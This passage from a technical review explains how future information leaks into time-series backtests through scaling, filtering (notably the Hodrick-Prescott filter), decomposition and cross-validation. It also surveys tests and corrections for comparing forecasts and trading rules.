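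The size of the leak from scaling depends on the data. For a single series and an ordinary linear regression with an intercept, subtracting an input column's full-period mean changes no forecast, because the intercept adjusts to compensate. With many series the leak can be large. Suppose each shop's sales are divided by that shop's highest monthly total. A shop that has just sold a record 420 bicycles gets the value 1 if it never does better, but 0.7 if it later sells 600. The 0.7 therefore leaks the fact that a better month is coming. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) avoids this by taking the minimum and maximum from the training months only. A few test months may then fall outside the expected range, which does no harm in that study because its network's last layer is linear.

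Hossain and Gani instead standardise each day by the mean and standard deviation of all days so far. The same raw value then gets a different scaled value on different days, and the earliest days have too little history for a reliable standard deviation. Packages such as tsfeatures and catch22, which condense a whole series into a handful of summary numbers, need similar care. Hewamalage and colleagues advise computing these summaries from the training data or from each input window, but acknowledge that this can take a lot of computation.

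Outlier removal leaks future information when later values affect whether a value is kept or replaced. The Hampel filter replaces a value with the median of the window around it if the two differ by more than a set multiple of the window's typical deviation. Suppose monthly sales are 300, 310, 305, 315 and 420. With a centred five-month window, the filter keeps the 420 if the next two months are 425 and 430, but replaces it with 312 if they are 312 and 308. The model can therefore use a 420 in the cleaned data as a sign that sales stayed high. A trailing window replaces the 420 in both cases. If the jump is real, the trailing filter also replaces the 425 and accepts the new level only in the third month.

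Seasonal adjustment subtracts the usual excess or shortfall of each calendar month. The shop's seasonal factor for April is an average over ten Aprils, so April 2025 has a weight of one tenth in it. A model that has both raw and adjusted sales for April 2024 can subtract one from the other to get the factor. Multiplying the factor by ten and subtracting the excesses of the nine earlier Aprils gives the excess of April 2025. At an origin in December 2022 the owner had only seven Aprils, so a factor computed from those has a standard error about 20% larger. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier needs no factor, but it adds the noise of the earlier month.

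Statistical agencies use more elaborate symmetric averages, such as the Henderson filter, which need later observations that don't exist at the end of a series. *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (2009) shows that the automatic one-sided version of that filter gives nearly all its weight to the latest observation, so it smooths very little and its estimates are extremely volatile.

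### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

Economists often split a series such as GDP into a smooth trend and a cycle around it. The most popular tool is the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, which chooses the trend values τₜ that minimise

Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ (τₜ₊₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₋₁)²

The first sum keeps the trend close to the data yₜ. The second penalises changes in the trend's slope, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0 the trend equals the data, and with a very large λ it is a straight line. Nearly everyone uses λ = 1,600 for quarterly data. Hodrick and Prescott derived this value from a rule of thumb that a large quarterly movement is about 5% for the cycle and 1/8% for the trend, which gives (5 ÷ 1/8)² = 1,600.

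The Hodrick-Prescott trend at each date depends on the whole series, including later data. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) works out the weights for λ = 1,600. In the middle of a long series, the current quarter gets 5.6% of the weight. The weights are symmetric and add up to one, so the later quarters together get 47%.

The effect is easiest to see on a random walk, where the next change is unpredictable. An unexpected rise next quarter lifts every later value by the same amount, so it raises this quarter's trend by 0.47 of that amount and lowers this quarter's cycle by as much. Adding up all the weights gives a correlation of about −0.37 between this quarter's cycle and next quarter's change, so the cycle appears to explain 13% of the variance of a change that can't be predicted. Hamilton describes the trend and cycle as having "an artificial ability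 to 'predict' the future". Exactly half of the cycle's variance comes from changes that have not happened yet.

Hamilton found the same in real data. Quarterly changes in US share prices and consumption were hard to predict from past changes in either series, though share prices may have helped a little in predicting consumption. After HP filtering, the cyclical components of both series were highly predictable from their own past and from each other.

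The one-sided filter removes the leak by applying the ordinary filter at each date t to the data up to t and keeping only the last trend value. Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020) point out in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter* that each new observation changes the two-sided estimates for all past dates but leaves the one-sided estimates unchanged.

Both versions are special cases of the Kalman smoother and the Kalman filter, which estimate something hidden, such as a trend, from noisy observations. The smoother uses the whole record for every date, while the filter uses only data up to that date. Hamilton shows that if the trend's slope follows a random walk, the cycle is pure noise, and the variance of the cycle is λ times that of the changes in slope, the smoother gives the ordinary HP trend and the filter gives the one-sided trend. Many programs offer both sets of estimates,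 and a backtest should use the filtered ones. The variances also have to come only from data up to the origin, because estimating them from the whole record leaks a little future information into the filtered estimates.

The one-sided trend can differ greatly from the two-sided trend. For US share prices, Hamilton's two-sided trend is almost flat through the 2000s, so the crash of 2008 appears as a temporary dip. The one-sided trend falls in the recession because an observer in early 2009 could not know that prices were about to recover.

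Wolf and colleagues compared how the one-sided and two-sided filters treat swings of different lengths. With λ = 1,600, a 17-year swing should count as trend, but the two-sided filter lets 1% of its variance into the cycle and the one-sided filter lets in 8%. Short swings belong in the cycle, but the one-sided filter keeps only about 80% of their variance, while the two-sided filter keeps almost all of it. Wolf and colleagues recommend running the one-sided filter with λ = 650 and multiplying the cycle by 1.1513. These constants come from the mathematics of the filter, not from any particular series, so they are safe to use in a backtest. They do not remove the delay that every one-sided filter has. Some designers accept less accuracy to shorten it, and *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (2026) constructs predictors with an explicit trade-off between accuracy and timeliness.

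Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, compared the two filters on the GDP of 27 EU countries and concluded that the one-sided filter spreads the bias of the two-sided filter's last values over the whole series. This is a serious fault for a historian of business cycles but an advantage in a backtest, because a forecaster at each past date had only such a last value to work with. Bank regulators are in the same position, and the Basel III rules recommend the one-sided filter for measuring excess credit. *The Holt-Winters filter and the one-sided HP filter* (2022) reports that the one-sided filter's trend is almost the same as that of the Holt-Winters method, an old forecasting technique that updates a level and a slope with each new observation.

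Hamilton's objections go beyond leakage. Even the one-sided trend and cycle change predictably when the original series does not, and estimating λ from the data usually gives a value near 1, not 1,600. Hamilton proposes regressing the value eight quarters ahead on the four most recent values, with the fitted value as the trend and the error as the cycle. For a random walk, the cycle is the change over two years.

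In a comment also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, Moura (2022) replies that Hamilton's method has the same faults as the HP filter. The correlation between successive quarters of the cycle was 0.89 with Hamilton's method and 0.76 with the HP filter for share prices, and 0.90 and 0.81 for consumption. Hamilton's trend also lags the data by two years, and his choice of eight quarters is as arbitrary as the HP filter's λ. Moura argues for using the two methods as complements.

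Other comparisons are also mixed. Schüler (2018), in *On the cyclical properties of Hamilton's regression filter*, found that Hamilton's method gives more robust estimates at the end of a sample but emphasises cycles longer than ordinary business cycles. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, tested the methods on artificial series. According to Moura, Hamilton's method did better on simple series and the HP filter did better on complex ones.

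Much of this dispute is about which cycles are real, which a forecaster does not have to settle. Filters can create cycles that are not in the data. Pollock's *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data* produces slow waves by filtering 120 points of noise. But if the filter uses only the past, such a wave is at worst a useless input, and the forecaster will see this in the errors on the original series. The forecaster can try several one-sided filters and keep the one with the lowest validation error.

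The inputs to Hamilton's method are at least eight quarters old, but analysts usually estimate its regression coefficients from the whole record. In a backtest they must re-estimate the coefficients at each origin, or use the plain two-year change, which has none.

### Wavelets and mode decomposition

Wavelet and mode decompositions split a series into several components, from slow swings to fast ones, that add up to the original. Forecasters hope each component will be easier to predict than the sum. The method is popular for forecasting river flow, electricity demand and tourism, and many studies decompose the whole record before splitting the components into training and test sets. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, warned hydrologists that such components contain information from future values and produce falsely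 low errors. Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Two-stage Variational Mode Decomposition and Support Vector Regression for Streamflow Forecasting*, cite five studies from 2015 to 2019 that criticise the practice.

Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, demonstrates the leak by decomposing Indian summer monsoon rainfall for 1871–1901, then 1871–1902, then 1871–1903. Each added year changed the component values for earlier years. Decomposing the whole record therefore makes the component values for 1901 depend on rainfall long after 1901.

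Decomposing again at each origin, using only the data up to then, stops the leak into the forecast but creates a mismatch between the training rows and the forecast row. The decomposition needs neighbours on both sides of each point, so at the end of the data it has to fill in the missing ones, which distorts the last values. Most training rows come from the middle of the record, where both neighbours exist, while the forecast row always comes from the distorted end. The model therefore trains on better inputs than it gets when it forecasts. The same mismatch affects centred averages and interpolation recomputed at each origin, where a training row for month s may still contain the value for month s + 1, which is the row's own target.

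Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Niyogi decomposes the data up to each year, keeps only the component values for that last year, and joins them into new series, so every row is an end point in training as well as in the forecast. *VMDNet* (2025), a model for electricity demand, decomposes each input window separately, so all windows have the same distortions and the model can learn to allow for them. Zuo and colleagues decompose monthly river flow for 1953–1998 together, then add later months one at a time, decomposing again after each. They mix the rows for 1999–2008 into the training data, so the model also learns from distorted end points, and test it on 2009–2018.

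Even when the procedure is good, a surprisingly accurate forecast of a series that looks like noise is reason to check the whole program. Niyogi found almost no correlation between one year's rainfall and another's, yet the model left only 14% of the variance unexplained on the test data.

### Anomalies, thresholds, growth rates and smoothed targets

A derived quantity can leak future information through its definition. An anomaly, for example, is the difference between a value and its long-run average. Suppose the shop sold 300 bicycles a month on average in 2016–2020 and 400 in 2021–2025. The average of the whole record is 350, so a typical month of 2018 has an anomaly of −50, which reveals that sales later rose. The anomaly is about zero when measured against the average up to 2018. Measuring a 2005 temperature against the 1991–2020 average causes the same problem in climate data. A fixed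 reference period is fine only if it ends before the first forecast origin.

A threshold computed from the whole series also leaks the future. If "busy month" means one of the best 12 of the shop's 120 months, growth will put most busy months near the end, and a model trained on the labels will learn how much the shop is going to grow. A fixed threshold, such as 400 bicycles, avoids this if the owner had a reason to choose it before the test period. Otherwise the owner has to recompute the top tenth at each origin from the months up to then, so the meaning of "busy" changes over time.

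A growth rate uses only past data if the analyst records it on the date the period ends. Growth from March 2024 to March 2025 belongs in the row for March 2025. Putting it in the row for March 2024 would leak a year of future sales, and a single wrong sign in the code that shifts the column can cause this.

Overlapping periods can also make a forecast look better than it is, even when there is no leak. Moura shows that Li's overlap formula for sums of monthly sales also applies to growth rates for random walks, so twelve-month growth has a correlation of 11/12 with its value the month before. A model that forecasts this growth one month ahead gets most of its score from changes that have already happened.

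Smoothed targets have the same effect, which epidemiologists often meet because they report seven-day averages of daily cases. Suppose the daily counts are pure noise with a standard deviation of 70. The trailing seven-day average then has a standard deviation of 70/√7, or about 26.5. On day t, a forecaster predicting the average for day t + 1 already has six of its seven values. Only xₜ₊₁/7 is unknown, so six-sevenths (86%) of the target's variance is known in advance, and the best forecast has an RMSE of 70/7 = 10. This forecast is legitimate because it uses only numbers available on day t. But an error of 10 against a standard deviation of 26.5 looks like skill, even though nobody can forecast the daily counts.

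Comparing the model with a no-change forecast does not expose the problem. The no-change forecast repeats today's average, so its error is (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₋₆)/7, with an RMSE of 14.1. A model can beat it by 29% just by replacing the oldest day in the average with the mean of past days. A fairer benchmark makes the same replacement. The tester can also score forecasts of the raw daily counts, or forecast at least seven days ahead, so that the target contains no known days.

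Using a centred average as the target also delays the training data. The seven-day centred average for day s + h includes day s + h + 3, so a training pair from day s at horizon h is available on day t only if s + h + 3 ≤ t, rather than s + h ≤ t.

### The truncation check

An analyst does not have to find these leaks by reading code. The truncation check finds most of them by running the program twice.

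1. Run all the pre-processing on the full record and save the resulting table.
2. Pick a date t, delete every raw value after t from all the input files, and run the same program again from the start.
3. Compare row t in the two tables. Any difference larger than rounding error means that the row depends on later data.
4. Repeat for every date in the record, training dates included.

For March 2025, the centred average from the full record is 350. With the data cut off at the end of March, the program returns either a blank or (300 + 330)/2 = 315, so the check fails. The trailing average for January to March is the same in both runs. The two-sided HP filter fails at almost any date, while the one-sided filter passes. If every row passes, each one uses only data up to its own date, and the analyst can compute the table once instead of at every forecast origin.

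Fonseca's test of changing a later value and rerunning everything, described earlier, detects the same dependence. Deleting the later values also reproduces the conditions of live use, so it reveals a program that crashes or changes its behaviour at the end of the data. Hossain and Gani deleted later values in their experiment by cutting the season off at 14 dates and training a new model at each.

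Checking a few random dates is not enough, because interpolation shows up only at dates inside a gap. If 5 of the shop's 120 months are missing, ten randomly chosen dates have a 36% chance of including at least one of them. Outlier removal is just as easy to miss, because it changes few values. For monthly data, checking all 120 dates takes little time. For large datasets, the analyst should at least check gaps, spikes, the turn of the year and the first few dates of the record.

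The check can only detect dependence on values that the analyst deletes, so it misses leakage through constants in the code. If someone computed the mean of the whole record and typed it into the program, both runs use it and the tables agree. The same happens with a window width, a value of λ or a number of wavelet components that someone chose after looking at the full series. A program that saves intermediate results can also pass wrongly if the second run loads a file that the first run saved.

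A backtest can still leak when its table passes this check. The check compares inputs, not the choice of training pairs or the tuning, so the analyst should also compare the two runs' final forecasts. If the program recomputes its features at each origin, row t will always pass, and the analyst has to test the training rows separately by comparing row s from the run that ends at t with row s from a run that ends at s. The check also misses data with the wrong dates, such as national retail sales filed under the month they describe instead of their publication date. Cutting the file does not remove these figures, later corrections to old ones, or what a pretrained model has already learnt.

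## What can be proved about out-of-order validation and repeated backtests

A rolling origin keeps later data out of training, but it limits how much of the record can be used for training and testing. Let α be the share of the record in the smallest training set and β the share that the test sets cover. Li proves that if a scheme trains only on the past, α + β ≤ 1. If the earliest test month is month p, all the test months lie between p and the end of the record, while the model for month p can train only on the p − 1 months before it. With a 120-month record, testing on 72 months leaves at most 48 for training the first model. Ordinary cross-validation is not bound by this limit because it also trains on months after the test month, and for some models this does almost no harm.

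### When shuffled cross-validation is valid

In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the rows and then cuts them into K parts. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that this is valid for a time series if the model is purely autoregressive, meaning its only inputs are past values of the series, and its errors are uncorrelated from one date to the next.

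Suppose the shop's model forecasts one month ahead from the last 12 monthly totals. Row s has the target yₛ and the inputs xₛ, the 12 totals before month s. Sales follow yₛ = f(xₛ) + εₛ, where f is the best possible forecasting rule and εₛ is the part of the month's sales that past sales cannot predict. The analyst hides row s, fits a rule f̂ to other rows and forecasts yₛ. The miss is εₛ + [f(xₛ) − f̂(xₛ)], and its square is

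εₛ² (noise) + [f(xₛ) − f̂(xₛ)]² (learning error) + 2εₛ[f(xₛ) − f̂(xₛ)] (cross term)

The error of a live forecast also includes the noise and the learning error. Its cross term averages zero because next month's noise, εₛ, is unrelated to the data the model learnt from. Cross-validation therefore estimates the live error correctly if its own cross term averages about zero.

The hidden value yₛ also appears in later rows, which the model may train on, but only as an input. For example, the row for May contains April's sales, and a model fitted to that row learns to output May's sales. The model could reproduce April's error only by recovering it from the targets of other rows, and if the errors are uncorrelated, those targets contain almost no information about it.

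*lassopack* (2019), a guide to statistical software, points out that an autoregression with more lags than it needs still has uncorrelated errors. Analysts can therefore use cross-validation to find which of several flexible models has overfitted. In simulations by Bergmeir and colleagues, cross-validation compared well with testing on the end of the series.

The argument fails when the model leaves out dependence that exists in the data. Suppose the model uses only last month's sales, although a good spell for cycling lasts several months. Its errors then run in the same direction for months at a time. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and f̂ puts a weight of 0.2 on the error of the month after the hidden one, the cross term averages −0.2 times the noise variance, while the learning error rises by only 0.04 times that variance. The model therefore looks better than it can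 be in use, when the later month has not happened yet. Overlapping targets have the same effect. When Li forecast sums of 20 successive random returns, shuffled cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes, although the outcomes were unpredictable.

Analysts can check for this problem by testing the model's residuals for leftover correlation, for example with the Ljung-Box test. If the test finds any, the cross-validated error is probably too low. The test may miss correlation in a short record, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it.

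The argument also fails when the series drifts. Suppose sales jump from about 300 a month to about 400 in January 2021 and stay there, and the model forecasts by looking up the most similar earlier months. In February 2021, a live model has almost no months near 400 in its training data. A cross-validated model has trained on most of the months from 2021 to 2025, so it forecasts the new level easily. Li shows that leaving a gap around the test month cannot fix this, because even months far in the future are at the new level.

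Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that the cross term is generally not exactly zero even when both conditions hold. In the counterexample, each value depends only on the previous value and a new error, yₛ = ρyₛ₋₁ + εₛ, and the analyst fits exactly that model. The error εₛ is part of yₛ, which is an input to the next row, so it slightly changes the fitted coefficient. The cross term is exactly zero for the last row, where all the training data come earlier, as in a live forecast. The bias vanishes as the record grows, but in a short record it can differ between candidate models and change which one scores best. Lusompa does not estimate its size.

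### Leaving out neighbours, or the whole future

When dependence is short-lived, analysts can use h-block cross-validation, which drops the h rows on each side of the test row from the training data. The shop's 12-lag model has 108 rows, for months 13 to 120. To test on month 60 with h = 3, the owner trains on months 13 to 56 and 64 to 120, which is 101 rows. hv-block cross-validation does the same around a block of several test rows. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) suggests such a gap for models whose misspecification leaves correlated errors.

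Li proves that if no single loss exceeds M, future training rows can change the expected loss at a test point by at most 2M × b(d). Here d is the distance from the test point to the nearest future training row, and b(d) measures how strongly the series up to one date depends on the series d or more steps later. The bound does not depend on the number of future rows. If b(d) shrinks in proportion to e^(−d/τ), widening the gap by τ months divides the bound by about 2.7. The result is limited because analysts have to estimate τ from the same short record.

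Neighbouring rows of an autoregression share most of their inputs, so b(1) is large, yet shuffled cross-validation works. Li's explanation is that the bound covers every possible model, including those that could exploit the dependence, while a well-specified autoregression cannot exploit it.

Some other time-series models estimate a hidden level from the whole record, so if the analyst leaves out one value, they fill the gap using the data before and after it. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) gives an example with 2,000 simulated points, where each value of the hidden level is 0.9 times the last plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out one point at a time does not measure forecasting performance in this example, because a model that knows the values on both sides has an RMSE of about 0.74, while the best forecast from the past alone has an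 RMSE of about 1 one step ahead and 2.15 ten steps ahead.

*Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) recommends leaving out all future observations when the task is to forecast. Leave-future-out cross-validation is essentially a rolling origin with an expanding window. Bayesian models can take hours to refit, so the paper's method reweights an earlier fit where possible and refits only when that approximation becomes poor.

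A valid estimate of error can still lead to the wrong choice of model when data are few. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, simulated series that depend on their own past and on outside variables, with 500 datasets at each of three strengths of dependence. On each dataset, they used 10-fold cross-validation to choose between two simplified models, one of which left out a useful variable. Cross-validation chose the worse model more often as dependence grew when they scored each test point separately, but the rate hardly changed when they scored the points of each test block jointly.

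Joint scoring helps because it accounts for whether the misses are related in the way the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts that the misses in two neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9. Under this model, two misses of one standard deviation are about 13,000 times as likely to be in the same direction as in opposite directions. Scoring each month separately gives the same result in both cases. Cooper and colleagues recommend simple pointwise methods when dependence is weak and the result is clear, and joint scores otherwise, even if the eventual task is to forecast one step ahead. They also found that setting some of the procedure's parameters too low or too high led to more wrong choices.

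### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold distinguishes between comparing forecasts and comparing models, and to compare models he would rather fit them to the whole record. The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, compares forecasts. For each date, the tester subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's, then divides the average difference by its standard error, allowing for correlation between dates. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and the differences behave stably over time, the result is approximately a draw from a standard normal distribution. In Diebold's example, a survey of forecasters predicted US inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, compared with 1.92 for a forecast taken from bond prices. The tester can use the test to judge whether a lead of that size could be luck, without knowing how anyone made either forecast.

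Economists went on to use such tests to choose between models, splitting the record and simulating forecasts on the later part. Diebold objects that this throws away information, because the analyst has both models and all the data. If one linear regression is a special case of another, the errors are normal and the larger model is true, the standard F-test on the whole record is the most powerful test available. Bayesian comparisons also use every observation. If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, choosing the one with the lowest simulated forecast error will find it, given enough data. The Schwarz criterion will too, with less work and no discarded data. Li adds that complicated models usually need more data, so a comparison based on short training sets favours simple ones.

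The usual reply is that a simulated test imitates use. The shop's owner wants to know how large the misses would have been under the whole routine, including the cleaning, tuning and retraining, in a market that kept changing, and does not need to know which regression is true. Li describes rolling-origin testing as a rehearsal of this routine, and Diebold acknowledges that comparing models across structural breaks is a challenge for full-sample methods too. Full-sample methods also do not estimate how a retrained, repeatedly tuned model would have performed in use.

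Simulated tests need many forecasts to distinguish a better model from a lucky one. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and measured how much their mean squared errors (MSEs) differed by chance. The table shows how high the ratio of the larger MSE to the smaller must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, when each forecast's errors are normal and uncorrelated over time.

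| Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | 20 test points | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

Confirming a 20% reduction in MSE (a ratio of 1.25 between the two models' MSEs) takes about 160 test points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and fewer than 80 if their errors are nearly the same. The shop's 34 overlapping forecasts can therefore confirm only a large improvement, unless the two models are very similar.

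Ashley's examples show how fragile results from smaller test samples are. Over 96 quarters, a model of US share prices had a 16% lower MSE than the no-change forecast, which narrowly missed significance in the Diebold-Mariano test, at the 6% level. In a wheat-market comparison with only 16 quarters, a 19% MSE reduction seemed significant. When Ashley dropped a single extreme quarter, the reduction fell to 15% and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

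An analyst can also find a lucky result by trying different training-window lengths. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list exchange-rate studies whose windows range from 93 months (under 8 years) to 104 quarters (26 years). A researcher who tries many lengths and reports the best will find forecasting ability too often, and one who picks a single arbitrary length may miss real ability. Rossi and Inoue compute the test for every length from 15% to 85% of the sample, take the largest result or the average, and compare it with critical values that allow for the search. When they applied this method to exchange rates, the evidence that economic models could forecast them became stronger. The method corrects only for the choice of window, so a researcher who also tried 20 sets of predictors needs a further correction.

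### The best of many useless rules

Searching through many models can produce a false success even if each backtest is free of leakage. Traders usually judge a trading rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the interest rate on safe assets, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A worthless rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured annual ratio over Y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√Y, or 0.45 for five years.

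Suppose a trader tests 100 independent worthless rules. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.5, so the best rule will typically show an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 × 0.45, or about 1.1. With 10 rules the figure is 0.7, and with 1,000 it is about 1.45. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes the resulting minimum backtest length. To bring the expected best Sharpe ratio down to 1, the trader needs about 6.3 years of data for 100 worthless rules and about 10.5 years for 1,000. Even for a single rule, it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is more than noise, according to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019).

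Selection also makes leakage worse. Li notes that choosing the best of many configurations favours the one that best exploits a leak. A leak that barely improves the average configuration can therefore determine which one is chosen.

White's Reality Check, published in 2000, tests the best rule while accounting for every rule the researcher tried. The researcher records each rule's daily gain over a benchmark, then creates many artificial histories by resampling blocks of days, using the same days for every rule. The researcher subtracts each rule's original average gain, so that no rule has a real advantage, and records the best result in each artificial history. The actual winner is convincing only if it beats nearly all of these results. Using the same days preserves the similarities between rules, so trying 100 slight variations of one rule raises the threshold much less than trying 100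 unrelated rules. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that Hansen refined the test in 2005 by changing how it centres the artificial results, which makes it better at detecting a rule that works.

Bailey and Lopez de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) needs no resampling. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives it as

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

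SR₀ = √V × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ]

SR is the rule's daily Sharpe ratio over T days, N is the number of trials, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ allow for lopsided returns and extreme days. V = (1 + SR²/2)/(T − 1) is the variance of a measured Sharpe ratio, and γ is about 0.577. The square bracket in the second line approximates the average maximum of N standard normal draws, so SR₀ is the average measured Sharpe ratio of the best of N worthless rules. The DSR is the confidence that the rule's true Sharpe ratio exceeds SR₀.

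Suppose the best of 100 rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,260 trading days, with normally distributed returns. Its daily ratio is 0.094 and SR₀ is 0.071, which gives a DSR of 0.79. Without an allowance for the search, SR₀ would be zero and the confidence 0.9996. To reach a DSR of 0.95, the rule would need an annual ratio of about 1.9. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had recorded 545 trials when it evaluated its main strategies on 139 test days. For one of those strategies, SR₀ was 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, and none of its strategies had a Sharpe ratio close to that.

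Harvey and Liu's method starts from the same idea but produces a reduced, or "haircut", Sharpe ratio. It converts the ratio into the probability that a worthless rule would do as well, adjusts that probability for the number of trials, and converts it back. With five years of data and 100 independent trials, a ratio of 2.5 falls to 2.1, 1.5 falls to 0.8, and 1 falls almost to zero. A flat discount, such as halving every Sharpe ratio, would therefore be too large for the best rules and too small for mediocre ones.

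All these corrections depend on an honest record of what the researcher tried. A trader who tests 100 rules and reports 10 lowers the five-year bar from about 1.1 to 0.7. Nobody can count the rules that other traders tried on the same prices before one became well known enough to test. But the formula for SR₀ treats the trials as independent, so it is too strict when many are near-copies. Li cites another approach, by Dwork and colleagues (2015), which adds noise to the scores the researcher sees on the held-out data. The noise limits how much the researcher can learn about those data and allows many more tests on them.

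None of these corrections detects leakage. A trading rule that uses the next day's price might show an annual Sharpe ratio of 10 over five years, and it would pass them all, even if they adjusted for a million trials.

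## Experiments that run the same forecast with and without leakage

An analyst can measure the effect of a leak by running the same forecast with and without the later information and comparing the scores. Ideally both runs use the same model, data and test dates, so that the leak is the only difference. Few published comparisons achieve this, because removing a leak usually changes something else too, such as the number of training rows. To tell which score was closer to the truth, the analyst also needs the model's error on later data that neither run used.

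### Eleven ways of estimating error

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 methods of estimating a model's forecast error with the error the model actually made on later data. They took 62 real series of half-hourly, hourly or daily values, typically a few thousand values long, and cut each at 70% of its length. They used each method to estimate the model's one-step-ahead RMSE from the first part alone. Then they retrained the model on the whole first part and measured its actual RMSE on the remaining 30%. If a method estimates 46 and the actual RMSE is 50, the method has understated the error by 4.

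Four of the methods were forms of ten-fold cross-validation. One shuffled the rows, one kept them in contiguous blocks, and two also dropped training rows close to the test rows. The other seven trained only on data from before the test period. One tested once on the end of the data, one tested at ten randomly chosen dates, and five used versions of a rolling origin.

On the real series, cross-validation tended to understate the error and the time-ordered methods tended to overstate it. The ten tests at random dates came closest to the actual error on average. An earlier study of Twitter data, which Cerqueira and colleagues cite, found the same two biases.

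The ranking changed when they separated the 31 stationary series, whose average, spread and correlation between dates stay constant, from the 31 others. On the stationary series, shuffled cross-validation gave the best estimates and the ten random dates came second. On the non-stationary series, the two kinds of holdout test were the best and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. This fits the theory that shuffling is valid if the model captures the dependence in the data and the series does not drift.

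Cerqueira and colleagues also simulated three stationary processes, with 1,000 series of 200 values each. When each value depended on the three before it, a rolling origin with a gap ranked first and the single test on the end of the data ranked last. When each value depended on the previous random shock, cross-validation ranked best and the rolling origins worst. In the seasonal process, the methods were close together. So the best method varied even without drift. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that earlier simulations favoured cross-validation partly because its ten tests were compared with a single holdout.

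These results do not isolate the effect of leakage, because the methods also train on different amounts of data. Each model in ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90% of the data, the single holdout trains on 70%, and the first model of a ten-block rolling origin trains on only 10%. Models trained on less data are usually worse, so time-ordered tests may overstate the final model's error for that reason alone. However, varying the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values had no noticeable effect on the accuracy of the estimates. The results are also mostly average ranks, which show which method came closest but not by how much in RMSE.

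### Cutting windows before a split

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, changed one step in a single pipeline. They forecast daily mean temperature from 1,462 days of records with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Each example is a window of ten input days and one target day. The leaky version cuts windows from the whole record and then divides them into training and test data. The clean version divides the record first and then cuts windows within each part. The table gives the mean RMSE in degrees over repeated runs.

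| Split | Days ahead | Clean | Leaky | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80% for training, last 20% for testing | 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 | −0.2% |
| | 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 | +2.5% |
| | 3 | 2.03 | 1.98 | −2.6% |
| Ten folds in contiguous blocks | 1 | 1.94 | 1.86 | −3.7% |
| | 2 | 2.09 | 1.68 | −19.3% |
| | 3 | 2.89 | 2.30 | −20.5% |

With the 80/20 split, the order of the two steps made almost no difference because the "leaky" version leaks very little. For forecasts one day ahead, the last training window has day s + 1 as its target, and the first test forecast is made from that same day, so every training target is already known and nothing leaks. For forecasts three days ahead, only two training targets are still unknown when the first test forecast is made.

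The ten-fold result is harder to interpret because the clean runs at two days ahead varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.47 across ten runs. Given that variation, the true fall in RMSE could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. At three days ahead, the gap is about six standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Leakage may still not account for the whole difference. At two days ahead, only about 11 of some 1,300 training windows in a typical fold contain test-period temperatures among their inputs, which seems too few to remove a fifth of the error. The two versions also differ in other ways. The clean version can't score the first 11 days of each 146-day fold, because it has no earlier days in the fold to use as inputs. If the program joined the training data from either side of the fold before cutting windows, some clean windows would also span a gap of nearly five months,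 which would raise the clean error for a reason unrelated to leakage. The leaky model also had a lower error two days ahead than one day ahead (1.68 against 1.86), which is odd for a temperature forecast.

Both ten-fold versions also train on data from after the test fold, so a forecaster could not have achieved even the clean score at the time. The comparison measures only the additional effect of cutting the windows too early.

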